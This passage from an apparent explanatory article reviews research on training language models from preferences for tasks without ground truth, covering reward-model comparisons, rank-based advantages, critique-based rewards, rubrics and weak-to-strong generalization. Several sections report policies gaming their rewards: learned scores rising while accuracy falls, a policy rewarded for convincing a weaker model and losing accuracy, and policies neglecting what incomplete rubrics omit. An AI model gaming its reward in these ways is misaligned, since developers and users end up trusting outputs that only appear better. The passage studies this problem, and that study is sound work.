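Zhao and colleagues think this bias explains why RLHF has worked better for following instructions and for safety than for reasoning. If they are right, raters' mistakes should do little harm when a model writes a polite reply and much more when it carries out a long investigation, even though neither task has a ground truth.

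### One reward model, opposite results

Aggarwal and colleagues used some of the same reward models for mathematics and for open-ended instructions. For the open-ended runs, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. In one run, the judge was a copy of Qwen3-1.7B without this training. It scored answers in pairs, giving each answer 0 to 10, and scored every pair in both orders. An answer's reward was its average score over all its pairings.

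GPT-4o then judged the trained policies on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and GPT-4.1 judged them on ArenaHard, which has hard prompts and creative writing. The table shows the win rates for policies that reasoned at length. The mathematics column gives the accuracy of separate policies trained on the hard-to-check mathematics problems.

| Reward | Mathematics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
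|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.2 | 39.2 | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Athene-RM, 8B | 29.8 | 42.6 | 38.0 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 36.0 | 47.2 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge | 38.8 | 49.2 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |

Athene was the worst reward in mathematics and scored highest in creative writing, although its lead over the Qwen judge there is within the margin of error. The Athene-trained policy got worse on hard prompts while its creative writing improved. These results undermine the premise that a reward model fails in similar ways across tasks, so its failures on one task are a poor guide to its failures on another.

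The win rates can't show whether Athene is good at judging stories or merely shares GPT-4.1's preferences, because GPT-4.1 is itself a learned proxy for what readers want. Bias in such a proxy can inflate the measured gain. On AlpacaEval, Athene's policy gained 3.4 points on the ordinary win rate but only 0.5 after a correction for the judge's preference for longer answers. The correction did not reduce Athene's gain with policies that answered directly, so length doesn't explain every improvement.

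### How far training is pushed

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) introduced rank-based advantages in *GOPO*, and these later did about as well as a verifier in mathematics. They argue that a reward model trained on comparisons ranks answers more reliably than it estimates how much better one is than another, so training should use only the order of its scores. They tested the idea on summaries, chat and instruction following, with no ground-truth-trained policy for comparison.

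GPT-5 judged the summaries and chat answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the answer that won most of these criteria won overall. At matched training steps, the rank-trained 8-billion-parameter model beat the one trained with ordinary GRPO in 57% of summaries and 53% of chats, averaged over the published checkpoints and sampling settings.

Larger updates may explain part of that lead. With G answers per prompt, the average squared advantage is 1 under GRPO and

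4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

under ranking. With the eight answers used here, that comes to 1.71. The rank-trained policy therefore tends to move further from the starting model in the same number of steps, and the comparison does not hold KL divergence fixed. Choi and colleagues also took the rank-trained policy at the point where it reached GRPO's best reward on held-out prompts, often after about half the steps. Compared with the final GRPO policy, it won only 50–53% of the time. Ranking clearly sped up training, but there is less evidence that it led to better answers in the end.

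The single mathematics run that combined ranks with a process reward model also showed only a small gain.

It is difficult to say whether developers optimize harder on uncheckable tasks. When Pronesti and colleagues tripled the length of training on summed rewards, the learned score rose while accuracy fell. On an open-ended task, a developer would have seen only the rise and might have kept training. Developers who know about this danger may instead stop early. Published open-ended runs are fairly short, at no more than about 500 steps in Choi and colleagues' experiments, so they provide little evidence about what happens under heavy optimization.

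### Partial checks on open-ended tasks

Some open-ended tasks have a part that a program can check. IFEval, a test of instruction following, checks requirements such as a length limit or a ban on commas. These checks can reveal a failure that a judge of overall quality misses.

*ENGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from a test of whether human critiques improve reward models. The reward models critique two answers and then choose one. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly for bad reasons, and ordinary training rewards it anyway.

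They had 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with a person's written critique. From these critiques, a helper model learned to list the points that a good critique should cover. Another helper marked each point as correctly covered, missing or wrong. During training, a wrong choice earned nothing, and a right choice earned 1 plus a bonus proportional to

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points covered correctly, u the number missing and e the number wrong. A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. With the bonus, the share of right choices that rested on an unreliable critique fell from 26% to 17%, with GPT-5.5 judging how well the critiques agreed with people's.

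The researchers then used the reward models to train a 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. A program scored IFEval, and language models scored the other two tests, with GPT-5.5 scoring creative writing.

| Reward model learned from | IFEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | ArenaHard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Choices only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
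| Choices and critiques | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

Training on choices alone raised both judged scores but lowered the checked score, IFEval, by 1.1 points. A developer who looked only at the judged scores would have missed the drop. It amounts to only about six prompts and could be chance, though two earlier methods that use human critiques also lowered the IFEval score.

Adding critiques with Li and colleagues' method improved all three scores, so people's reasons seem to contain useful information that their choices leave out. But some of the improvement may have come from Qwen3.7-Max instead of the people, because this powerful language model turned the critiques into lists of points and labelled the examples for the helper that marked them.

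Rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer, provide another partial check. Pronesti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 23,500 multiple-choice medical questions, then tested it on 2,242 open-ended ones without further training. Each open-ended question had an expert's reference answer and a rubric with weighted criteria. Claude Opus 5 judged each criterion separately.

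The policy trained with correctness-first ranking met 48.1% of the weighted criteria, and the one trained only with a verifier met 45.4%. This 2.7-point lead is close to the 2.5-point lead on multiple-choice tests, so the advantage of combining the two rewards carried over to questions with no single right answer.

The policy trained only on process rewards scored 19.1%. The low score, and the large gap it suggests between learned and checked rewards, may reflect formatting more than medical knowledge. The researchers had also been unable to get usable multiple-choice answers from this policy. Claude was given only the text inside the policy's answer tags, and an answer cut off before that point counted as empty. Pronesti and colleagues give no rubric score for the starting model, so it is unclear whether any of the three policies improved on open-ended questions.

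Checking whether an answer mentions a particular side effect, as a rubric might require, is easier than deciding which of two answers is better. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include, and a policy trained on it could neglect everything else, as policies trained on incomplete unit tests do.

### Why the gap could be larger or smaller

Success on many open-ended tasks comes in degrees, so comparisons lose information that they would keep if answers were either right or wrong. Raters may also be unable to check what they read, and trained policies can make errors harder to catch.

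The ground truth sometimes becomes known too late to correct either problem. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes that gains in researchers' productivity are obvious immediately, while scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so people optimize for the wrong thing. A policy trained on reviewers' immediate reactions to research could do the same.

Other considerations point to a smaller gap. If only people's preferences matter and the raters are the people the output is for, the raters can hardly be wrong about what they prefer. The reward model can still misrepresent those preferences, and overoptimization can still occur.

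Mistakes may also cost less when there is no single right answer to miss. Suppose a reward model puts the second-best of four answers first:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Loss from picking the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores on a maths problem | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True scores on an essay | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Degrees of success therefore both hurt and help preference training. A choice between two answers doesn't record how much better one is, but many wrong choices do little harm because the answers differ only slightly. The balance depends on how often a large difference looks small to raters. An essay with one dangerous piece of medical advice is more like the maths problem, because raters can overlook a single error that matters a great deal.

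### Hiding the answers on purpose

Researchers can simulate an uncheckable task by withholding the answers to a checkable one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a weak model stands in for a human supervisor and labels examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Researchers then score the stronger model against the withheld answers. The tasks include chess puzzles, where the label is the best move.

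The natural yardstick is the same strong model trained on the true answers:

share recovered = (S_student − S_teacher) / (S_truth − S_teacher)

Suppose a weak model solves 40% of chess puzzles, and a strong model solves 52% when trained on the weak model's labels and 70% when trained on the real solutions. In this invented example, the weak labels recover 12 of the 30 percentage points between the weak model and the strong model trained on real solutions, a recovered share of 40%. In the experiments, strong models generally beat their weak teachers but often did much worse than they could with true labels.

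A student model can outperform its teacher because it already has much of the ability from pretraining, and the teacher's labels mainly indicate which task to perform. The student may ignore the teacher's scattered errors but learn the systematic ones. The theory in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) identifies the teacher's quality and the training objective as the main limits. It also predicts that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's mistakes.

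One of its results is that when the model predicts a quantity instead of a category, the student's error is, under certain assumptions, lower than the teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the teacher's error were 0.30 and the disagreement 0.05, the student's error would be at most 0.25. Researchers can measure the disagreement without knowing the truth, which makes the result attractive for uncheckable tasks, but they would have no direct way to confirm the assumptions.

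These experiments test what happens when a supervisor makes mistakes, though a small model's mistakes may not resemble a person's. They provide less evidence about optimization against the supervisor's judgments, because the student learns from fixed labels and never searches for answers that the supervisor overrates. Kirchner and colleagues added that optimization pressure by rewarding a policy only for convincing a much smaller model, and found that the policy's accuracy could collapse.

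### Better judges, human scores and a growing divide

Aggarwal and colleagues believe that language models that reason before judging can supply rewards for both checkable and open-ended tasks. Their open-ended experiments support judging answers side by side. On ArenaHard's hard prompts, the policy's win rate was 5.3% when the Qwen judge scored answers one at a time, 8.5% when it scored them in pairs, and 10.1% when it scored them in groups of three. In creative writing, pairs did best, at 14.7%, compared with 12.4% for single answers and 13.1% for groups of three. However, the judge gave every answer a numerical score, so the rewards contained information about magnitude, and the results don't show that choices without scores are enough.

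This approach also seems to need a judge that is more capable than the policy. In mathematics, training the 32-billion-parameter judge on labelled answers made it about 10 points more accurate. The same kind of training barely improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model at judging its own answers, and the resulting policy scored 37.8%, below the 38.8% reached with the untrained judge. Developers of the most capable models may have no stronger judge available. On an uncheckable task, they would also lack the reference answers that were used to label the best mathematics judge's training data.

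Zhao and colleagues argue instead that people must add some grounded scores to their comparisons, for example by flagging especially poor answers or rating how strongly they prefer one answer to another. How to design scores that track true value is still an open question.

Choi and colleagues advise discarding the magnitudes that a reward model infers from choices, whereas Zhao and colleagues want people to report magnitudes directly, so the two proposals don't conflict. Neither helps when raters can't recognize a bad answer, because a person persuaded by invented evidence will probably give the answer a high score as well as choose it.

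*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Its evidence includes a test in which frontier AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers. Human experts reviewed the papers and unambiguously rejected them. The win rates above, by contrast, did not come from human experts.

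The rejections don't show that learning from preferences caused the failures. Long, messy projects may be hard for other reasons, and developers may have put more effort into tasks they can check. Narayanan describes limitations in the agents' creativity and judgment, and accepts that these limitations could disappear soon. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations with newer models.

To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of one model on the same open-ended task, one with bare choices, one with written critiques and one with human scores. Experts would then judge the results without knowing which copy produced them. The open-ended studies by Aggarwal, Choi, Li, Pronesti and their colleagues all used language models for this judgment.
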